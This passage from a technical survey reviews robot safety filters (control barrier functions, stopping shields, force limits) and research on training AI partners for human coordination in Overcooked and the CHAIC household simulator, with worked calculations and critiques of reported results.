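If the minimum distance is 0.3 metres and $\alpha$ is 2 per second, a robot 0.8 metres from someone standing still has a margin of 0.5 metres and may approach at up to 1.0 metre per second. At 0.4 metres from someone approaching at 0.5 metres per second, the limit is $2 \times 0.1 - 0.5 = -0.3$, so the robot must retreat at 0.3 metres per second or faster. A rule of the same form keeps Yang and Mavrogiannis's carrying robot away from walls, but it doesn't have to account for an obstacle moving towards the robot.

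The guarantee therefore depends on accurate information about how the person moves. If the robot in the second case wrongly treats the person as stationary, it will approach at 0.2 metres per second. The gap then closes at 0.7 metres per second, and the 10-centimetre margin disappears in 0.14 seconds. Even with accurate information, a robot at the minimum distance has to back away as fast as the person approaches, which it can't do if it is too slow or has a wall behind it. If it is holding one end of a table, backing away will also drag the person along.

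The derivation also assumes the robot can change speed instantly. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, replace the current distance with the smallest distance that would occur if the robot started braking now. They assume the person's acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes.

The conventional industrial rule assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot until it has stopped. Parma and colleagues use a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, and a minimum distance of 0.25 metres. With these values, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 0.35 metres before it stops, while the person covers 0.88 metres. The required gap is therefore 1.48 metres, compared with 0.60 metres if the person stands still.

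Parma and colleagues compared the controllers in 15,000 seconds of simulated pick-and-place work near a recorded person. The robot completed 41 laps with the conventional controller. With the new barrier, it completed 994 laps when it could leave its path freely, but reached only 63 per cent of its waypoints. With a version of the barrier that kept it near the path and adjusted its speed, the robot completed 789 laps and reached 93 per cent of its waypoints.

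This is a large gain, but the comparison doesn't include how often each controller broke the distance limit. In a live test of the 789-lap version, $h$ sometimes fell below zero while the robot was still moving towards the person, because it couldn't reverse quickly enough. Parma and colleagues conclude that the method "mathematically guarantees safety", but this can be true only if people move as the method assumes. They suggest a larger minimum distance as a remedy, which would reduce speed somewhat.

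### Keeping a stop ready

A safety shield can work with a simpler assumption, a top speed for every part of the body. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built one for a robot arm. The learned policy chooses a new target five times a second, and the shield checks the motion 250 times a second. Each check has three steps:

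1. The shield plans the next short piece of the intended motion, followed by a complete stop.
2. It calculates all the space the arm could occupy before it stops, and all the space the person could reach in the same time if no joint moved faster than 2 metres per second.
3. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm makes the move. If they do, the arm carries out the last stop that passed the check.

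The arm starts at rest and always has a verified stop available, so under the proof's assumptions it can't be moving when a person touches it. One assumption is that no part of the person's body moves faster than 2 metres per second. If stopping takes 0.3 seconds, the shield therefore has to allow for each body part moving up to 60 centimetres. The proof doesn't cover faster movements, which someone might make when snatching at a falling tool.

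In one simulated test, the arm had to reach random positions near a person working at a table. The unshielded robot hit the person in about 20 per cent of attempts, and the shielded robot never did. Both reached the goal about 65 per cent of the time. In another 10 per cent of the shielded attempts, the simulated person walked into the stationary arm, which Thumm and Althoff count as a safe collision.

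In a second test, the person blocked the direct route. Only the shielded robot learned to go around them, probably because collisions ended the unshielded robot's attempts early. Safety and task success therefore don't always conflict. Both tests used the same recording of a person, starting it at slightly different places and times.

*Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) combines this shield with eight simulated tasks that involve recorded human movements. Most tasks use the stopping mode. Handovers need contact, so the shield instead slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second before it can touch the person. The researchers trained robots on six of the tasks.

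| Task | Shield's response to possible contact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a position | Stop | Solved |
| Pick and place | Stop | Solved, with nearly 100 per cent success for the best method |
| Lifting an object together | Stop | Partial success |
| Robot hands object to person | Slow down | Partial success |
| Person hands object to robot | Slow down | Not solved |
| Stacking objects together | Stop | Not solved |

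The best method for pick and place gave the robot extra reward for choosing actions like those of a hand-written expert program, and the trained robot outperformed that program. Thumm and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to complex manipulation and complex human movement. All the robots trained with the shield, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

The simulated person can wait for the robot to finish a step, which makes the test more realistic than simply replaying a recording. In the lifting task, a policy trained on seven recordings did almost as well on two new ones. But the simulated person can't tire or struggle with a heavy load, so this result shows that the policy can handle new movements, but not whether it can handle people with different physical limits.

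### The cost in speed

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) replaces a fixed speed of 5 millimetres per second with energy limits that depend on the body part and on whether the robot could trap it. At the fixed speed, the last 5 centimetres of a handover take ten seconds. The researchers recorded six people doing five tabletop tasks, then simulated a robot arm with a blunt tool moving among them under different safety rules.

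| Safety rule | Share of unrestricted motion completed | Proven safe under the stated assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No, because of sharp tools |
| Stop only when contact becomes possible | 59.2% | Yes |
| Limit energy as if every contact could trap someone | 82.3% | Yes |
| Limit energy according to the type of contact | 92.6% | Yes |

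The people in the recordings didn't react to the robot, because it stood still while they worked. However, a test with a real moving arm gave similar figures, 93.7 per cent for the last rule and 55.9 per cent for the rule that stops the robot when contact becomes possible. A shield therefore doesn't have to slow the robot much if the shield can distinguish between kinds of contact.

The faster method makes the extra assumption that people don't actively move into a harmful contact. If the arm moves at 0.3 metres per second and a hand comes towards it at 0.9, they meet at 1.2 metres per second. In the collision model from the previous section, the force is then four times as high as if the hand were still. The method also uses body sizes only up to the 95th percentile and relies on someone to tell the system when a larger person is present.

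Emergency stops can be unpleasant even when they prevent an injury. In the 2023 experiments by Thumm and colleagues, the shield took over in 2.5 per cent of steps on a reaching task near a person. Replacing risky actions before they triggered a stop reduced this to about 0.25 per cent, with little or no loss of performance. In a full attempt of 400 steps, that is a drop from ten stops to one. A constrained learner with a limit on stops failed to learn a good policy for this task, even after extensive tuning.

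In theory, a safety filter need not reduce a robot's performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a robot trained inside a filter can reach the best safe policy if the filter prevents every violation and is no more restrictive than necessary. But a filter that plans for the fastest possible human movement will block actions that would be harmless around the actual person.

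When a filter is added only after training, its corrections can push a robot into situations that were rare in its training data (*Intervention-Robust VLA*, 2026). The paper's remedy is to train the robot on demonstrations that complete the same task by different paths.

### Allowing contact but limiting force

Some tasks require a robot to touch a person. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to pick small objects from an open palm. Their reward gives 500 points for reaching the object, adds points for gentle contact and subtracts them for force above 50 newtons. Other terms discourage jerky movement and large steps near the hand.

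With the researchers' weights, a contact at 10 newtons earns 580 points from the reaching and force terms, and one at 60 newtons still earns 480. Gentler contact therefore scores higher, but touching the object scores better than not reaching it, even above the safety limit, until the force reaches 300 newtons. The force term still helped in simulation. Without it, 52 per cent of runs exceeded 50 newtons, compared with 13 per cent with it and 0.2 per cent with the full reward.

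Mulkana and colleagues compared ContactRL with two constrained methods, SAC-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), in 1,000 simulated episodes.

| Method | Success | Violation rate | Mean force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.17% | 0.20% | 9.90 N |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.60% | 0.20% | 14.77 N |
| CPO | 33.33% | 2.41% | 6.09 N |

ContactRL was much more successful than SAC-Lagrangian but had the same violation rate. The violation rates don't match the paper's counts of one violation each for ContactRL and SAC-Lagrangian and seven for CPO. In 1,000 episodes, those counts would give rates of 0.1 per cent for the first two and 0.7 per cent for CPO.

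On the real arm, the researchers added a filter that limits the kinetic energy of the gripper to 0.30 joules. For the moving mass they assume, 0.93 kilograms, this allows a top speed of 0.80 metres per second. They argue that the filter keeps the force below 50 newtons, but the collision formula from the previous section gives about 106 newtons for a free hand at that speed, using the stiffness that Behrens and Zimmermann measured for the back of the hand. The palm would have to be less than a quarter as stiff as the back of the hand for the force to stay below 50 newtons.

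In 360 handovers with 12 people, the measured forces were much lower. All were below 10 newtons, and 95 per cent were below 7. The robot must have touched the hand far more gently than the energy limit required, so these results are better evidence that the learned motion is gentle than that the filter works.

The participants also helped, as the researchers had told them to act cautiously and some moved their hands to make up for the robot's errors. In half of 30 separate reaching trials, the arm missed its target by more than a centimetre. The force differed noticeably between people, although the degrees of freedom in the statistical tests match eight participants instead of 12.

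### When the constraint is wrong

A safety filter can enforce a constraint perfectly and still be unsafe if the constraint is wrong. This matters most when the robot has inferred the constraint from demonstrations. The filter will allow dangerous actions if the robot missed a prohibition, and it will block harmless ones if the robot inferred a prohibition that doesn't exist.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that inverse constraint learning recovers the states from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid failure, not just the failure states themselves. The learned boundary therefore depends on how the demonstrator moves.

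Suppose a person moving towards a glass cabinet at 1 metre per second can stop in 10 centimetres, but the robot needs 25 centimetres at the same speed, as in the earlier braking example. If the robot uses the person's boundary and starts to brake 10 centimetres from the cabinet, it will hit the glass at almost 0.8 metres per second.

One precaution is to let learned constraints add to the designer's limits but never relax them. A wrongly learned constraint can then cause unnecessary stops, but it can't permit more force or a closer approach than the designer intended.

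Some newer filters accept a different constraint each time they run. *AnySafe* (2025) performed about as well as a filter trained for one fixed constraint, and also adapted to others. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that accepts constraints written in words. In block-stacking tests, the filter guided the arm to the specified block at least 80 per cent of the time in all but one setting. That is useful for choosing blocks, but a filter that fails one time in five would not be acceptable for limiting contact with a person.

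### Fitting the filter to the person

*Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026) adapts a barrier function to the person steering a drone. The person feels the filter's interventions as forces through the controls, then edits a few moments of the replayed feedback. The method adjusts the barrier's gains to match these edits, with separate gains for different kinds of obstacle.

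Changing $\alpha$ in the earlier example has a similar effect. With $\alpha$ at 1 instead of 2, the robot may approach a still person at no more than 0.5 metres per second when it is 0.8 metres away, but the minimum distance remains 0.3 metres. In simulation, the learned gains brought the feedback closer to the specified preferences, and the method also ran on a real drone. A full user study has not yet been done. The method learns how a person wants the filter to intervene, which may differ from what keeps that person safe.

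The review *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a humanoid robot whose policy takes a safe force limit as an input. Training varied the limit between 5 and 15 newtons, so a carer could in principle choose a lower limit for a frail person without retraining the robot. However, training does not guarantee that the policy will stay within the limit, so enforcing it would require a separate filter.

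## Simulated partners in cooperative games

A safety filter can keep a robot from hurting someone, but it doesn't teach the robot to be a useful partner. The robot has to learn that by practicing with many kinds of partner, and people can't provide enough practice. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained each agent for a billion steps of a cooking game. A person playing at five steps a second, the speed used in their trial with people, would need more than six years of non-stop play to match that. Most researchers therefore train with simulated partners and bring in people only for the final test.

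### The kitchen

Most of this research uses Overcooked-AI, which Carroll and colleagues built as a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen divided into squares. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At each step, both cooks act at the same time, and each can move one square in any of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. In the researchers' trial with people, a game had 400 steps and lasted a minute, so each step took 150 milliseconds.

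The five original layouts pose different problems.

| Layout | Kitchen | What the cooks have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared space | How to stay out of each other's way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two rooms, one better placed for filling pots and the other for serving | Who does which job |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop | Whether to walk clockwise or anticlockwise |
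| Forced Coordination | Two rooms, neither of which has everything needed to make and serve soup | What to pass across, and when |
| Counter Circuit | A loop around a long counter | Whether to hand onions over the counter or carry them round |

### Why a partner's mistake costs more than an opponent's

In the two game trees from the first section, an opponent's blunder raised the program's score from the expected 3 points to 7, while a teammate's blunder cut it from 8 to 1. The difference comes from how the program plans in each game. If $a$ is the program's move and $b$ is the other player's, the expected scores are

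$$V_{\text{compete}} = \max_a \min_b R(a,b), \qquad V_{\text{cooperate}} = \max_a \max_b R(a,b)$$

In the competitive game, the program assumes the reply that hurts it most, so it scores at least 3 points whatever its opponent does. In the cooperative game, it assumes the most helpful reply, so it scores at most 8 points and may score fewer if its partner replies differently.

Suppose a program can choose a safe move that earns 5 points whatever its teammate does, or an ambitious move that earns 8 points normally but only 1 if the teammate blunders. If the teammate blunders with probability $p$, the ambitious move earns $8 - 7p$ points on average, so the safe move is better once $p$ exceeds 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Playing only with copies of itself does not teach an agent how large $p$ is for a person.

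A partner's apparent mistake may just be a different habit. Carroll and colleagues noticed that their self-play agents in Asymmetric Advantages used only the top pot. If the person filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting at the top one. In Coordination Ring, the agents acted as if everyone would walk in one direction at any given stage of the work, and kept bumping into anyone who went the other way until that person gave up.

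### Training with a copy of human play

To see whether human data would help, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing together online. They discarded games that were cut short or that scored less than roughly what one player could manage alone. This left 12 to 17 games per layout, each about 1,200 steps long. They split the games in half and used behaviour cloning to train a separate model on each half. One model became a training partner for the agents, and the other was a human proxy for testing them. The only agent that trained with the proxy was one the researchers included as a reference.

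The researchers trained the main agent by reinforcement learning with the first model as its partner. On most layouts, an agent paired with a competent model from the start never learned to cook, because the model earned the points for both of them. The researchers therefore started with self-play and gradually switched to the model. They compared the resulting agent with one trained only by self-play and with agents from a population of three that trained with one another.

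The self-play and population agents did extremely well when paired with themselves, but with the proxy they struggled to match a plain behaviour-cloned player. The agent trained with the human model beat both and came closer to the reference agent.

The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model again scored significantly higher overall than the other two. It did best on three layouts and about as well as the better of the other two agents on the rest. But its advantage was smaller than with the proxy. The researchers removed 41 games, out of 300 at most, in which people did nothing, the recording was too short, or the person mainly got in the agent's way, apparently to see what it would do. With those games included, the lead over self-play narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.06$). That analysis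 matters too, because people will probably test a real machine's limits in the same way.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the advantage shrank because people, unlike the proxy, adapt to their partner. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried soup to the counter by the same route, even when someone was in the way. People learned to keep that route clear, which raised the self-play agent's score. The agent trained with a human model had fewer odd habits for people to learn, so it gained less.

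There are other likely causes. Both models copied the same kind of players by the same method, so the training model was probably closer to the proxy than to a new person. The models also played poorly on the two hardest layouts, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. After the trial, the researchers improved the agents' training settings but updated only the simulated results, so the simulated scores and the trial scores come from slightly different agents.

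Carroll and colleagues also considered a rival explanation for the whole result. A cloned player is erratic, so an agent that trains with one meets a wider range of situations than it would in self-play. Perhaps any sufficiently varied partner would work, whether or not it imitated a human. They thought this unlikely, partly because their population agents had also failed, but a population of three offers little variety.

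### How to build a partner population

Strouse and colleagues tried a much larger population with no human data. Their method, fictitious co-play (FCP), works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, each from a different random seed, the number that determines the network's starting values. Because they learn apart, one may come to walk clockwise and another anticlockwise.
2. Keep three copies of each agent: one from before training, which acts more or less at random, one from the point where it earned half its final reward, and the finished agent. The early copies stand in for less skilled partners and cost nothing extra to train.
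3. Freeze all 96 copies so that they stop learning.
4. Train one new agent by reinforcement learning, with a randomly chosen copy as its partner in each game. Its network has a memory, so it can use the partner's first moves to work out how to play with them.

For a population of $K$ frozen partners $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, the new agent's policy is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi, \pi_k)$$

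where $J(\pi, \pi_k)$ is the expected return of the pair. This is the objective from the first section with the population in place of the people the robot might meet, so it produces a good partner for people only if the population resembles them in the ways that matter. Freezing the partners is essential, because partners that kept learning would adapt to the new agent and spare it the trouble of adapting to them.

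Including early copies in the population mattered most. With a human proxy, the FCP agent's team delivered 10.6 soups per game when the population included early copies and 4.7 when it contained only finished agents. With a partner that acted at random, the team delivered 8.6 and 1.0 respectively. Varying the design of the partners' networks helped only when the population had no early copies. Increasing the number of seeds from four to 32 raised deliveries with the proxy from 8.4 to 10.6. Using 128 seeds gave 10.8, a difference within the random variation between training runs.

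In the human trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents and earned 10 cents for every soup. They delivered significantly more soup with the FCP agent than with a self-play agent, an agent from a jointly trained population of 32, or an agent trained with a cloned human. They also preferred it to each of the others, although the preference over the agent trained with a cloned human was only just significant ($p = 0.047$). In the recordings, the FCP agent used the two pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot, which may explain why the FCP agent was easier to work with.

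This result revived the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely. However, Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per layout and reserved half of that data for building the proxy, so the agent trained with a cloned human had a poor source to learn from. Their trial shows that training with a large simulated population can beat training with a small amount of human data, but it leaves open how the two compare when there is more human data.

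### Making partners differ on purpose

Simulated partners trained with different random seeds may still play alike. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a game in which two players score by meeting at any one of four landmarks. Groups of four self-play agents covered only 2.8 of the landmarks on average, and in one group all four agents settled on the same landmark. Later methods therefore reward partners for differing from one another.

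*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021), or MEP, gives the population a bonus for being unpredictable as a whole. Let $\bar\pi$ be the average of the partners' policies. The bonus is proportional to its entropy $H(\bar\pi)$, which is high when many actions are about equally likely. Teiletche and colleagues split it into two parts:

$$H(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(\pi_k) + \text{JSD}(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K)$$

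The first term measures how random each partner is, and the second, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much they disagree. Suppose two partners come to a fork. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, the entropy is 0.69, and all of it comes from disagreement. If both toss a coin, the entropy is also 0.69, but all of it comes from randomness. Both pairs get the same bonus, even though an agent would learn about two habits from the first pair and none from the second.

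MEP also ranks the partners by the new agent's current score with each one and chooses the difficult partners more often. With four partners and the simplest weighting, the easiest appears in 10 per cent of games and the hardest in 40 per cent. This shifts training away from the plain average score, which an agent can raise by getting even better with partners it already plays well with.

People also differ in what they enjoy doing. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, gave simulated partners hidden preferences by adding a private reward for certain events, such as picking up a dish. A partner with a strong enough preference will keep fetching dishes even when the pot is empty, which a partner trained only on the team's score would have no reason to do. Agents trained with these partners did better than agents trained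 with earlier methods when paired with cloned players, scripted players and people.

A third group of methods looks for partners that can't work with one another. The new partner $\pi_k$ earns points for success with its own copy and loses them for success with any existing partner:

$$\max_{\pi_k} \; J(\pi_k, \pi_k) - \lambda \max_{j \ne k} J(\pi_k, \pi_j)$$

But a partner can satisfy this formula by recognising a stranger and wrecking the game. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, measured how often this happened in a version of the meeting game that ended if anyone left the field. Partners trained with the formula ended 59 per cent of their games with strangers early. A later method, CoMeDi, begins some training games with a mixed pair, then lets the new partner control both players and rewards it for what they earn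 from then on, so ruining the position lowers its own reward. CoMeDi cut the figure to 9 per cent, and Loo and colleagues' method cut it to about 1 per cent.

#### Generating new partners

All of these populations contain a fixed number of partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced GAMMA, which learns to produce new ones from recorded games. An encoder network compresses a game into 16 numbers, $z$, meant to capture a player's style and skill. A decoder network predicts the player's next action from $z$ and the game so far. Training also keeps $z$ close to a standard normal distribution, so researchers can draw a random $z$ for each game and get a plausible partner, often a blend of recorded ones.

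A small number of human games can steer this process. The researchers encode these games, average the codes to get $\bar z$, and draw new partners from a normal distribution centred on $\bar z$ instead of zero. They also briefly retrain the generator on these games.

Eighty people then played with the resulting agents on Counter Circuit and on a harder version in which the cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin it. The table gives average scores.

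| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit, without GAMMA | Counter Circuit, with GAMMA | Harder version, without GAMMA | Harder version, with GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP population | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi population | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP population | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human games | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP population and human games | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

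GAMMA improved most of the scores. The gain for the MEP population on Counter Circuit was not significant, however, and with human games alone the score on the harder version fell. On that version, the best agent's lead over the one trained with a cloned human was also not significant ($p = 0.43$). In Liang and colleagues' table, the best agent beat the highest-scoring baselines by 20 and 9 per cent, although they write that it beat the most competitive ones by 60 and 43 per cent.

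A generator can't fix gaps in the population it is trained on. None of the partners in the CoMeDi population had learned to use tomatoes, so the generated partners didn't use them either.

The agent trained with a cloned human beat the FCP agent on both layouts, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues had found. Liang and colleagues used eight seeds for their FCP population instead of the earlier study's 32, and their kitchens and human recordings were also different. Whether human data beats a simulated population therefore seems to depend on the amount of human data, the size of the population, and how many strategies the task allows.

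#### Partners written by a language model

PopGen searches for different descriptions of players instead of different movements. A language model writes many short descriptions of possible players, such as a cook who concentrates on getting onions into pots, then selects the best and turns each into a small program. A second model checks screenshots and records of the program's games to judge whether it behaves as described, and a third suggests corrections until the program matches its description in most games.

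Teiletche and colleagues trained agents with four such partners and tested them with four hand-written partners that the language models had never seen. Their version of Overcooked also gives points for intermediate steps, so its scores cannot be compared with those above.

| Test partner | PopGen | Self-play | FCP | MEP | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fills pots | 36 | 12 | 12 | 17 | 11 |
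| Fills pots and starts them cooking | 341 | 242 | 150 | 113 | 81 |
| Fetches dishes and serves | 53 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 141 |
| Waits for soup, then serves | 53 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 112 |
| Average | 121 | 63 | 41 | 34 | 86 |
| Worst partner in each training run, averaged over five runs | 31 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11 |

PopGen has the best average and the best worst case, but one partner accounts for its lead in the average. With the other three partners, PopGen averages 47 and CoMeDi averages 88. PopGen's worst-case score of 31 has a standard deviation of 45 over the five runs, so at least one run must have scored about 11 or less, which is no better than CoMeDi.

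Self-play and FCP scored zero because their training partners spent most of their time fetching onions and filling pots, so the new agents never needed to learn those jobs. When they were paired with a partner who only served, neither player cooked. But serving made up less than 1 per cent of the kitchen actions of all 20 self-play agents examined, which suggests that those agents were badly trained. Strouse and colleagues' FCP agents, which had far longer training and many more partners, delivered about ten soups a game with a human proxy.

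A separate experiment varied the number of different PopGen partners while keeping the amount of training the same. Every agent trained with one or two partners failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst-case result improved, reaching as high as 39, and the average levelled off after four. The researchers have not yet tested PopGen with people.

### Does more variety cover more people?

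The case for training with a population of partners assumes that a more varied population is more likely to include someone like the next person. Whether this holds depends on what counts as variety. If one cook fetches onions along the top wall and another along the bottom wall, their movements differ at nearly every step, but both need a partner who serves. An agent that has learned to help the first gains little from training with the second. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) therefore argues that a population should cover the best responses to possible partners, and that the usual measures of diversity lack a sound justification. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) gives an example from another meeting game, where training with partners that differed only superficially would not have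 produced a robust agent.

Adding partners without adding variety doesn't help either. In *ZSC-Eval* (2023), which compares training methods on a common set of test partners, FCP performed no better with a population of 36 than with one of 24.

Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, most directly challenge the idea that more diverse training populations produce better partners. They produced the most behaviourally diverse population they could measure in Overcooked, but the agent trained with it coordinated worse with new partners. None of the diversity measures they tried was a good indicator of success. Populations worked better when they made it easier for the agent to learn to infer what its partner was doing. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with people in *Unifying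 Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. The agent that did best with people had trained with the least varied overall of the four populations they measured, although it had also trained in many different kitchens.

Few studies check whether simulated partners cover people's actual habits. Loo and colleagues had 40 people play with agents trained on three populations of such partners, then grouped the players by how often they fetched dishes, how often they picked up onions, and how much they moved. An agent that copes with every habit should score about the same with each group. The three agents had similar team scores overall. Loo and colleagues conclude that the agent trained on their own population varied least across all the habits. Its scores did vary least for dishes and movement, but they varied most for onions. Players who picked up many onions delivered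 1.3 more soups than average with it, and those who picked up few delivered 1.3 fewer.

Even a perfect score on this test would be hard to interpret, because people who fetch more dishes are often better players. A difference in soups delivered could reflect their skill instead of the agent's failure to adapt. The players also came from one university, with a median age between 18 and 25, so the test doesn't measure how well a population of simulated partners covers older or less practised people.

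### Habit and skill, but rarely strength

These populations are still the standard. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) uses FCP, MEP and GAMMA as baselines, and the 16 simulated partners in *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) differ in playing style and skill but not in physical ability. Every cook in Overcooked moves at the same speed, carries one item at a time and never tires. A kitchen layout such as Asymmetric Advantages can put one cook at a disadvantage, but the disadvantage would disappear if that cook changed rooms.

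A copy of an agent from early in training is a poor substitute for a physically weak person. The copy chooses actions badly, so its partner often does best by doing the whole job alone. A person with tired arms may know exactly how to get a table through a door, and needs a partner who takes more of the weight but follows their lead. An agent trained only with early copies may treat that person as incompetent.

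People bring some physical differences to these games. One participant in Strouse and colleagues' trial liked partners that accepted tomatoes and plates from them, because the participant moved more slowly than the agents. Carroll and colleagues tested a planning program and found that much of its lost performance with the proxy came from assuming perfectly efficient movement. One of PopGen's other games, Level-Based Foraging, comes closer to representing limits on strength, since two players have to combine their carrying capacities to collect larger items. But its test partners differ in which item they go for and whether they wait for their teammate.

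*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) makes the related criticism that population methods train a policy for one task and don't learn a model of the current partner's capabilities that could carry over to another. If a robot trained this way found out while moving a table with someone that they can't lift more than 10 kilograms, it would have to learn this again when they moved a sofa.

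A population of simulated partners could include physical limits by giving each partner its own feasible set of actions, as in the formal models of the second section, and shrinking that set during the game to imitate fatigue. Each partner would have to train with its limit in place, in a game where objects have weight, because people who know their own strength plan around it. If its actions were blocked only after training, it would keep trying to lift objects that were too heavy for it.

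## Experiments in simulated physical worlds

*Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) presents CHAIC, a set of household and outdoor tasks in a three-dimensional simulator, where the simulated person has bodily limits. In most tasks, the person has to find about ten objects and carry them to a particular place while an AI helper works alongside. The helper sees colour and depth images from its own viewpoint and has to work out from the person's behaviour what they want and what they can't do.

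The tasks include an unrestricted adult for comparison and four people with limits. A child 1.2 metres tall can reach up to 1.5 metres. A wheelchair user can reach equally high, struggles to pick up anything below 25 centimetres, and can get stuck behind furniture. A frail adult has one-sixth of the helper's strength. Someone walking a bicycle moves slowly, has to park it before picking anything up, and has a child who may run away.

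### Actions beyond a limit

People in CHAIC sometimes succeed at things beyond their limits. If $\delta$ is the amount by which an action exceeds a limit, the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{e^{-\delta/\alpha}}{\beta}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how far the chance of success drops as soon as the person passes the limit, and $\alpha$ sets how slowly it falls after that. Suppose $\alpha$ is 50 and $\beta$ is 2 for the frail adult, whose strength is 100 units. This person can always lift a 90-unit chair, but lifts a 110-unit table 41 per cent of the time and a 200-unit sofa 7 per cent of the time. If an action exceeds two limits, as with a heavy box on a high shelf, the simulator multiplies the two chances.

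A helper can therefore learn a lot from one failure. Actions within the limits succeed, so a failed lift means the object is too heavy or out of reach. The simulated person also tries to collect any wanted object they find. This removes the ambiguity of the refused load in the second section.

### Eight tasks and several kinds of helper

The main score is the transport rate, the share of wanted objects that the person and the helper delivered before time ran out.

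| Task | Person | Difficulty | Alone | With language-model helper | With informed helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Unrestricted adult | None | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Low target | Wheelchair user | Wanted objects on the floor | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Obstacle | Wheelchair user | Obstacles between most rooms | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| High target | Child | Wanted objects high up | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
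| High goal location | Child | Destination high up | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| High container | Child | Baskets high up | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Shopping | Person with a bicycle | Slow movement, and a child who may run away | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Moving house | Frail adult | Heavy furniture | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The language-model helper uses a video network to classify what the person is doing and whether the action succeeded, with 86 per cent accuracy on validation clips. GPT-4 then picks the next step based on a text summary of the scene. A vision-language helper, based on GPT-4o, also receives the last ten images. A rule-based helper follows hand-written rules and collects objects without working out which ones the person wants. Another helper picks its plans at random. The informed helper follows the same rules as the rule-based one, but it is given the person's goal and identifies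 every object correctly.

In the obstacle task, the language-model helper raised the transport rate from 0.07 to 0.42. The rule-based helper reached 0.44, so much of this gain didn't require understanding the person. In the moving-house task, where all the furniture had to go onto the truck and the helper was six times as strong as the person, even the random helper raised the rate from 0.17 to 0.48.

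The two better helpers in the obstacle task seem to have helped in different ways. The language-model helper delivered 45 per cent of the objects itself, compared with 19 per cent for the rule-based helper. Du and colleagues noticed that the language model often carried objects alone when it should have cleared a path first. The transport rate does not distinguish between these two kinds of help, but a wheelchair user might much prefer the clear path.

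Another score, goal inference accuracy, is the share of the helper's deliveries that the person wanted. It ranged from 0.25 to 0.74 for the language-model helper and from 0.82 to 0.91 for the informed one. None of the main scores directly measures whether a helper recognised the person's limits. The informed helper's results don't show this either, because its rules don't refer to those limits. In the shopping task, the language model's instructions include the fact that the person moves slowly, so it doesn't have to infer that limit.

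The researchers trained one helper to estimate limits, using an earlier method called Smart Help. Its estimates were good, with a mean squared error of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in five of the eight tasks the team delivered less than the person did alone. This is probably because the part that chose actions had only 10,000 training steps per task, which already took a day on the slow simulator.

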